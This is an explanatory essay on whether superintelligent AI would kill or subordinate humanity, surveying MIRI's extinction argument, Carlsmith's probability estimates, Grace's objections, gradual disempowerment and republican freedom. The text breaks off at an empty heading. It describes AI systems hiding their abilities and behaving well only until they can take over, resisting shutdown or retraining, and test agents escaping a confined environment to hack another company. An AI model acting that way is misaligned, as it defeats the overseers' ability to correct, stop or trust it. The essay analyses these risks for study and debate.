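# Would Superintelligent AI Destroy or Subordinate Humanity, and What Would It Take to Prevent It?

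## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One of its oldest questions is whether AI that far surpasses human ability would destroy humanity, rule it, or live peacefully beside it. Some argue that people will lose control of the future once machines surpass them, so only action taken before such machines exist can work. Others think humans and machines could stay on good terms indefinitely, through trade and law or because the machines would be friendly toward people.

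Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, found no expert consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is and no widely accepted estimate of how soon one could come. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted published expert statements into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI and then die out or permanently lose its power. The second expects the first state or company with such AI to dominate everyone else, which assumes that the owner can control it. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning civilisation. People who think humans and superintelligent AI could have lasting good relations don't fit neatly into any of these camps, because many of them accept that the AI would be overwhelmingly powerful but deny that this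 must end in disaster.

### Superintelligence and its possible outcomes

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task, including science, strategy and persuasion. The chess program Stockfish does not qualify, because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades, illustrates the minimum with a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow such a nation down, so its technology would not advance ten thousand times faster than ours.

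No superintelligence exists as of December 2026. But the strongest AI models outperform skilled people at many tasks in programming, mathematics and science, and companies run them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, Veiga reports, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had hacked into other organisations. AI also does a growing share of the research that improves AI. In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that progress inside Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the most authoritative survey of the evidence, drew on contributions from more than 100 experts. It concluded that the systems of the time showed early signs of some of the abilities needed to escape human control, but at levels too low to make escape possible.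 The report came out in February, before the break-ins, so it describes an earlier generation of models.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions they object to. Suppose engineers discover an AI system diverting a country's electricity to its own data centres. They order it to shut down, but copies on foreign servers restore it within seconds, and the only remedy left is to cut the power that hospitals depend on. Loss of control can be local and brief, as when someone catches a runaway program after a week, or general and permanent. The worry about superintelligence concerns the permanent kind, which could lead to several outcomes.

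Extinction means that no humans remain. MIRI describes one way an AI system could cause it without hostility. In this scenario, the system builds machinery that copies itself, the factories multiply across the planet, and their waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, killing everyone as a side effect.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their collective future. People might still vote and parliaments might still pass laws, but AI systems would run the banks, armies and ministries, and no law would change what those systems did.

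Subordination means that humans live at the discretion of AI systems that could override them, whether or not those systems treat them well. *Darwin Among the Machines*, the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, gives the classic description. It predicts that humans will become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off for it. People can be subordinate without being disempowered. A superintelligence that could ignore election results but always honoured them would leave people subordinate, yet still in charge of their future for as long as the arrangement held. That could satisfy someone who counts only deaths and suffering, but not someone who values self-government for its own sake.

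### From Butler to Bostrom

Butler's letter already contains both sides of the present dispute. Writing as Cellarius, and partly in jest, Butler proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection, and that people were therefore building their own successors. He expected these successors to treat people kindly because they would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction, but only until machines could reproduce on their own. He then called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

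In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 lecture to a society in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* for the idea.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described how a machine could act against its owner's interests. Wiener started from draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that people might always be able to understand such a machine eventually, but that it can finish acting long before they do, when their criticism comes too late to matter. This speed makes the choice of goal critical. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed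 to maximise output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Such a machine is now called misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers or users intended. Wiener also saw a conflict in the idea of an intelligent servant, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

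Five years later, the statistician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now means rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's advice was the opposite of Butler's, because he thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

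The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into one systematic argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument relies on two theses about goals that he set out in 2012.

### Two theses about goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. By that definition, a highly intelligent system could aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to produce them.

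Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. A system with the goal of counting sand and one with the goal of curing cancer would both achieve more if nobody switched them off. Each would also have reason to keep its goal intact, since a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Bostrom noted exceptions to this tendency to preserve goals. For example, an agent might deliberately make keeping promises a final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would bargain with it otherwise.

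Agents can differ in patience as well as in what they want. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much an agent values a gain one period from now relative to the same gain today. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values a gain ten years away at about 35% of the same gain today (0.9 to the tenth power). With a factor of 0.99, the figure is about 90%. Arguments about whether a powerful AI would keep a bargain often depend on its discount factor.

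### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call disaster inevitable, and people who deny it, may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

The certainty claim is that any possible superintelligence would bring disaster, no matter who designed it or how carefully. Supporting it would require something close to an impossibility proof covering every possible design. A single workable design for a superintelligence that left people alive and free would refute the claim. If the disaster is extinction, the orthogonality thesis counts against the claim, because it allows a highly intelligent system to have concern for human beings as a goal. Bostrom notes in a footnote that such a goal may be logically possible without being at all easy to instil. If the disaster is subordination, the claim looks stronger, because even a kind superintelligence would leave people living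 at its discretion if it could override them.

The present-methods claim is that we should expect disaster if developers build a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques. The relevant evidence is about engineering: how training shapes a system's goals, whether good behaviour in weaker systems carries over to much stronger ones, and whether developers could try again after a failure. Even if the claim is true now, better methods could make it false later.

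The precautionary claim is that disaster is probable enough to justify acting against it. Supporting it requires evidence about the losses that acting would cause, as well as the risk. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if nobody acts, *r* the share of that probability that a policy would remove, *L* the loss if disaster comes and *C* the loss the policy itself would cause. On a simple expected-value calculation, the policy is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, a policy that halves a 10% risk is worth having if *C* is less than 5% of *L*. So the precautionary claim can hold at probabilities far below one half, but it fails if the policy would not work or would itself do comparable damage. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, made a claim of this sort when he suggested that governments work with a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity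 within 20 years. MIRI, which quotes that figure, also quotes Hinton putting the risk above 50% on another occasion. Such estimates are personal judgements, with no past cases of superintelligence to check them against.

MIRI's published position is the present-methods claim, although it has a reputation for making the certainty claim. *The Problem* calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It also accepts that ways of building safer AI exist in principle, though MIRI regards them as a long-term hope. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build a superintelligence with the right goals in six months if they had a textbook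 from a hundred years in the future. The central sentence of his later book with Nate Soares, as quoted by Lawfare, also makes the prediction conditional on "anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI is partly responsible for the confusion, because *The Problem* also states without qualification that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies.

Some of MIRI's critics also take the danger of an AI takeover seriously. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but rejects the idea that it is more than 98% likely. This disagreement is about the present-methods claim, and evidence that resolved it might not refute the precautionary claim.

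### Two meanings of "containment"

Confinement means restricting what an existing AI system can reach or do. Engineers might run the system on computers with no network connection, limit who may talk to it, or check its output before anyone acts on it. Preemptive containment means preventing or delaying the creation of superintelligence by limiting computing, research and development. Limits on computing are usually stated in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For example, a law could forbid training a model with more than a set number of FLOP.

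Confinement is the more natural idea and would be far easier if it worked, but a confined system is worth building only if people use its output. MIRI grants that one could bury a superintelligence deep underground, with no network or human contact, but points out that it would then be useless. Every answer that engineers let out gives the system some influence over the people who read it, and a superintelligence would by definition excel at persuasion. Companies also want their products to act in the world, so they have a steady commercial reason to loosen the restrictions. Wiener's point about speed also applies, because human supervisors may not understand what a fast system is doing until it has finished.

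In one of the break-ins that came to light in July 2026, confinement failed with AI well below superintelligence. OpenAI had been testing agents in an isolated software environment. Some of them found unexpected ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards. As Veiga notes, people had disabled some of the guardrails, so the episode is better evidence about the confinement a leading company used in practice than about the best that engineers could manage.

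Even perfect confinement in one laboratory would not constrain other laboratories. MIRI observes that when a cautious project halts because it finds that its system is dangerous, less cautious projects can carry on. People who doubt confinement therefore turn to preemptive containment, which has to bind every developer capable of building a superintelligence. MIRI first proposes an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would track the specialised hardware and restrict the work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could stop it if they chose to. The halt need not be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. But the halt does have to come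 early. MIRI warns that the point of no return is hard to predict, so governments that wait for unmistakable signs of danger may wait too long.

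## The case that superintelligence would end in human extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the best-known version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their colleagues at MIRI wrote *The Problem* separately from the book, but the reasoning is much the same. It makes five claims:

1. AI ability has no ceiling at the human level.
2. A superintelligence would very probably pursue goals.
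3. The goals would very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

The case for extinction also relies heavily on MIRI's argument, made under the third claim, that developers would get only one chance to set the goals correctly.

### Why a superintelligence would have goals

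MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best human scientists. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, but engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. An intelligence explosion could take AI even further. Events have supported the claim that progress won't stop at the human level more than the other claims in this case, since AI already outperforms skilled people at many tasks in mathematics and programming.

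In MIRI's sense, a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish meets a version of this test within the game. If an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop playing to win. MIRI argues that solving long problems in an unpredictable world is essentially the same as having a goal in this sense. A system that runs a large engineering project for years has to anticipate obstacles, change its plans and carry on. Companies are trying to build such systems because they would be valuable.

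This persistence is welcome if the system has the right goal, but a system with the wrong goal treats anyone who tries to switch it off or retrain it as another obstacle to plan around. Researchers have used several theorems to try to establish how general this tendency is, but MIRI's argument depends only on the tendency holding for the systems developers are likely to build.

### Why the goals would be the wrong ones

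To build a modern AI system, developers set up a neural network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, or more, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. MIRI calls such systems "grown" rather than designed. Developers don't write the system's goals into its code, and engineers can inspect every number without knowing which of them, if any, amount to a goal. Because the procedure rewards behaviour, it cannot distinguish a system that shares its developers' aims from one that behaves well for some other reason. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you, which doesn't make the tiger care whether you live.

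Researchers divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe to give to a system much more capable than its makers. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt any chosen goal at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Old stories about careless wishes are too hopeful in this respect, because developers cannot yet get a system to adopt the goal they choose.

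MIRI supports this mainly by comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes through children or other relatives. Yet people generally don't want to maximise it. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. MIRI argues from this that even a simple and exact training target can produce a mind that pursues something else, and that the mismatch may become serious only when the mind gains new powers.

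MIRI grants that training a neural network is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both processes find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them. In an exchange in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied that evolution is not especially strong evidence about how hard the problem is for people who are intelligently trying to avoid it. He seems to be right. Evolution shows that this kind of failure can happen, but nothing in natural selection checked for it, so it is weak evidence about how often careful developers would fail.

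### Why indifference would be enough

MIRI argues that a superintelligence whose goals have nothing to do with people would probably kill us. It would not need to hate us, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it. MIRI gives three reasons. First, the system could use the matter and energy in our air, water, food and sunlight for almost any other purpose. Second, people could build a rival superintelligence with different goals, so killing them would remove a threat. Third, even if people posed no threat, the system's industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Whether it might spare people a small share of the sunlight is a separate dispute.

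MIRI also has to show that the system would win. It expects technology to decide the contest, as it would between a modern army and an eleventh-century one. In MIRI's account, physical experiments are slow, so the system would rely on careful plans and simulations and run few real tests, as designers of space probes do. It would favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which can multiply and act much faster than anything built at human scale. It would conceal its abilities until it could strike decisively, and it could prepare several takeovers at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

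This is the most speculative part of the case. Carlsmith told Soares that stories of a sudden takeover get harder to tell without microscopic machines, engineered organisms and almost unlimited hacking. Soares thought some mixture of these, along with discoveries people haven't made yet, would easily be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs its own argument. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Anyone predicting extinction must also explain why the survivors could not adapt.

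MIRI's scenarios differ from an ordinary disaster because the cause would persist. A superintelligence that still had uses for the land and air would keep expanding into the places where survivors had taken refuge. But it would drive humans extinct only if its goals left no room for people anywhere, while humans would permanently lose power if they simply could not defeat it. The argument is therefore stronger for disempowerment than for extinction.

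### Why there might be no second attempt

Engineers usually get complicated machines to work by letting them fail and then fixing them, and AI developers rely on this more than most. MIRI argues that this method stops working once an AI system can take over. Before then, a system that has bad goals and understands its situation has good reason to behave well, because its developers would correct it if it misbehaved. Its behaviour therefore reveals little about what it would do with great power. The developers' theory about what their training achieves would get its first real test only once the system could take over, when a serious failure would leave nobody able to try again.

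Much depends on how abruptly that point arrives. Carlsmith objected to the picture of a single "big red deploy button" that people press with almost no idea of what will follow. In practice, developers release systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and withdraw them. One commenter on MIRI's essay similarly argued that it would be far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before obvious superintelligence arrived. MIRI answers that many of the important problems do not appear in weaker systems, so practice on those systems would not prepare anyone to solve them.

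The break-ins of July 2026 are the kind of early, recoverable failure that Carlsmith considered plausible in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He thought such failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Soares expected the world to fail to act on such warnings. He wrote that the coronavirus pandemic did ten trillion dollars of damage and governments still would not ban dangerous research on viruses, even though that research has far weaker commercial backing than AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Developers would therefore probably get some useful practice from early failures. The part of MIRI's argument that remains is that nobody can rehearse the moment when a system first has a real chance to take over.

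### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith broke a similar worry about the period up to 2070 into six steps and gave a probability for each, assuming all the earlier ones had come true.

| Step | Probability in 2021 | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
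| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

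Carlsmith's six figures from 2021 multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two steps now look much more likely than they did in 2021, since companies already compete to sell capable agents. If those two steps are treated as settled, the other four figures multiply to about 10%.

This argument assumes less than MIRI's. It does not require AI systems to be superintelligent in every field, a single system to dominate the world, or progress to be sudden. Its 5% estimate is for disempowerment, which might not include extinction, so it is not directly comparable with the more than 90% that MIRI's leadership gives for extinction.

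Someone who is nearly sure of disaster must be nearly sure of all six steps, or else reject this way of dividing up the problem. If each step has a probability of 95%, they multiply to only about 74%. To reach 90% overall, the average step would need a probability of about 98.3%, and to reach 98% it would need about 99.7%.

### Whether multiplying the steps misleads

Soares rejects estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. The arithmetic is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but Soares doubts that people manage to do this. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

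The steps also tend to be true or false together. If two events each have a 50% chance and the second always follows the first, the chance of both is 50%, but someone who treats them as independent will multiply and get 25%. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps may be connected in this way. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of defeating humanity, so a world that reached the fourth step would very probably reach the fifth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising his estimate for the fifth step for this reason.

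Soares's own estimates were an 85% chance that the relevant AI arrives by 2070, a 95% chance that safe versions are much harder to build, and a 95% chance that the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% comes from the chance that the AI doesn't arrive by 2070, since the last two estimates alone multiply to 90%. Soares then estimated all six steps and got about 69%, which he took as a sign that he was not immune to the fallacy either.

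A further objection is that there may be many more routes to disaster than to survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the basic difference between Carlsmith's model and Soares's. In Carlsmith's, disaster requires several things to go wrong together, whereas in Soares's any one of several failures is enough. As an illustration, Soares supposed that survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is only 22.5%.

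Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without all three. He also thought that some arguments do need many things to happen. Estimating the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, requires multiplying the probabilities.

In MIRI's account, a superintelligence might defeat people with a virus, with machines or by hacking. Having three options makes success more likely than having one, but all three require a system that has the wrong goals and acts on them against people. Extra methods of takeover can therefore raise the probability of the fifth step, where Carlsmith (40%) and Soares (95%) differ most, but not that of the third, where Carlsmith gave 40% and Soares 90%.

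### Grace's objections and the replies

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts looked for gaps in the general argument rather than quantifying it. Grace accepted that the risk is a reasonable concern but did not see how anyone could find disaster overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*.

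Grace first questions the idea of a goal. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, and so does an imaginary agent that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Many useful machines fall between the two. A robot could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of if-then rules, without looking for strange new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Jenner and Treutlein accept this for easy tasks. But they argue that a machine that reliably does something nobody has ever managed must find a method nobody has tried, and many such methods include gaining resources or manipulating people. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how many of the hard tasks people care about can also be done safely.

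Grace also doubted that an AI system's values must match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe when someone else's values shape the future. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answered that a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems that learn from many photographs produce faces with noses, and they might learn values equally well.

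Jenner and Treutlein distinguish a system that is slightly wrong everywhere from one that is right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few. A system trained to produce results that people approve of might learn to tamper with the sensors so that everything looks fine when it isn't, even though almost all of its training had given the right answer. They add that generating a typical face is an easier test than a superintelligence would have to pass. Searching for the image that a face-recognition program rates most face-like does not produce a face. A superintelligence would be searching hard for the best outcomes by its own standard, so errors of this kind would matter. This answers the comparison with faces, but it does not show that such errors would survive every later attempt to find and correct them.

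Another objection is that most human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations, not from individual intelligence. Grace notes that a genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians. An AI somewhat cleverer than any individual would therefore not be a match for society.

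Grace's point counts against the idea that the first slightly superhuman system would take over at once. Jenner and Treutlein reply that developers will keep building stronger systems until some could overpower everyone. In the later discussion, one reader observed that defences improve too. Only 168 soldiers began the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire, but no modern soldier can conquer a modern country alone. How reassuring this is depends on whether people can get trustworthy AI systems to help with the defence, and on whether AI systems would side with one another.

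Grace pointed out that a feedback loop can be slow, since technology has helped people improve technology for centuries. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is evidence that the AI feedback loop is now significant, but not yet that it will produce a sudden leap that leaves no time to respond.

Finally, Grace rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same logic they should have destroyed us, but most people regard them as a manageable problem. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it consists of a relatively small number of people who are hard to coordinate. AI systems may not have this limit. Still, the comparison shows that the argument depends on AI having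 a huge advantage in ability, not just power and imperfect goals.

### How confident people are

Grace also led the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions, run in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second outcome is only one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

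Individual estimates vary much more. Hinton alone has given both 10% and more than 50%, though only the lower figure had a deadline. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence until 2024, said in 2023 that the risk was probably between 10% and 90%. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, according to Veiga. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no number and, as quoted by Veiga, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

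These figures show that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI, but that MIRI's near-certainty is not. They can't establish who is right, because being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Some of the samples are also unrepresentative. Carlsmith admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and people who resign in protest are an even more select group. Averaging the figures would not help much, because some cover only extinction while others include disempowerment, and their time frames range from ten years to all of the future.

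In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts. One comparison paired Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

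## The case that humans would be subordinated without being attacked

The case for extinction depends on AI systems having the wrong goals and acting on them against people. Two other arguments don't depend on a hostile act. One is that people could lose their power because governments, companies and cultures stop needing them. The other is that people would lose their freedom under a superintelligence even if it were entirely friendly.

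### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment in 2025. The argument starts from why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly goes along with their rule. Even a culture needs people who find its ideas and customs worth passing on. An institution that badly mistreats the people it depends on tends to weaken itself, so it has some reason to look after them even when nobody forces it to.

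AI could remove this dependence gradually. As AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and people with less to spend have less influence over what companies produce. A state that can tax AI companies and use AI officials has less to lose from an unhappy public. In culture, ideas that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. AI systems that write most of what people read and act as companions to many could keep spreading such ideas despite the harm to the people who adopt them.

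Humans could be subordinated even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that keeps its human managers will lose business to one with cheaper and better AI managers, and states face the same competitive pressure from their rivals. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who thinks that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations therefore end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals were.

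If a state raised 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, a general strike that halted half of that activity would cost it 40% of its revenue, so ministers would have to negotiate. If AI companies then grew until taxes on them supplied 95% of revenue, the same strike would cost the state only 2.5%, and ministers could ignore the strikers even though people still had the right to strike.

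Schools and hospitals repay part of their cost because healthy and skilled people pay more tax. In this scenario, governments would get a better return from power stations and data centres. Governments have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, but automated police would not refuse unless someone had designed them to.

Elections would continue, and a party might promise to tax AI companies more and spend the money on schools. The companies could threaten to move their computers abroad. Voters would get most of their news from AI systems that those companies owned. The government's AI advisers might warn, correctly, that the tax would leave the country weaker than its neighbours. Today the economy, the state and the culture often correct one another, as when newspapers expose corruption or voters force factories to become safer. In this scenario, each would instead make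 it harder to restore human influence in the other two. Kulveit and co-authors argue that if human influence declined in all three, the loss could become effectively irreversible.

Others have described parts of the same process. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explored an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. This danger may therefore not require superintelligence. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, imagined that AI models could "accidentally take over the world" because society had come to rely on systems it couldn't understand (The Washington Times, 2025).

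### How likely people are to let it happen

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments are funded largely by oil and need little from taxpayers. Many are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a government that needs little from taxpayers doesn't always stop answering to them. Norway does still need people to staff its army, ministries and oil industry. No country has replaced its workers, taxpayers and soldiers at once, so there is no direct evidence about the most important part of the argument, which is how a government would treat people it didn't need.

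The best-known opposing view comes from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and courts also change slowly, partly because their mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish AI's capabilities from the power people give it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI, much as many manual workers once moved to running machines. They accept that AI could still worsen inequality and concentrate power.

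The forecast of slow adoption already looks doubtful in software. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Software companies face far fewer safety rules than hospitals, so this is weak evidence about society in general. But slow adoption would not refute gradual disempowerment, since the process could take decades. The forecast about supervision matters more. Companies and states will go on needing people if human supervisors keep improving the results, but competition will push supervisors out, as it did other workers, if they only slow the work down.

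A slow process would also give people time to react while they still have votes and bargaining power. Many already object to the AI industry's expansion. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is weak because people who are losing their jobs and influence might well interrupt that progress. A country that stopped AI progress would have to accept falling behind its rivals or persuade them to stop too. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a plausible result of unchecked competition, but it is much less clear that people would leave competition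 unchecked.

### Why a friendly superintelligence might still be a master

Suppose people avoid all this and build a superintelligence that truly cares about them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would still be a disaster for human freedom, however well the machines treated us. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck might become their pets.

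Sparrow relies on the republican theory of freedom. In the version developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices at will, even if they never use it. Pettit calls this domination. An enslaved woman with a kind owner may do as she likes all day, but only because the owner allows it. On the rival view, you are free as long as nobody interferes with you, so people would be free under a superintelligence that left them alone.

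Pettit does not count all government interference as domination. A law is compatible with freedom if the government has to take account of the interests and opinions of the people the law affects, and those people can effectively challenge it. For Sparrow, the ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow their government. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit its power. People would depend on its continued goodwill, and they would have good reason to flatter it for fear of losing that goodwill.

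Designers might try to guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he still thinks people would be unfree if the machine could harm them if it ever wanted to. Only a machine incapable of turning against people would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. Fixing a machine's motives permanently would also be dangerous, because any error in its idea of human interests would become permanent too.

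Sparrow's conclusion follows if we accept the republican theory and assume that a superintelligence would have overwhelming power. But the argument can't show how much the lost freedom matters compared with other things. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably prefer a kind master with a cure to an early death. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps accept such a master in some circumstances, but thinks the benefits would need to be spectacular.

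Keeping AI obedient to its owners would not solve the problem either, because the owners could then dominate everyone else. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes this point about today's AI companies, describing a world dominated by the most advanced models as authoritarian in structure, whatever the people who run it intend.

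### Whether people could give it sensible orders

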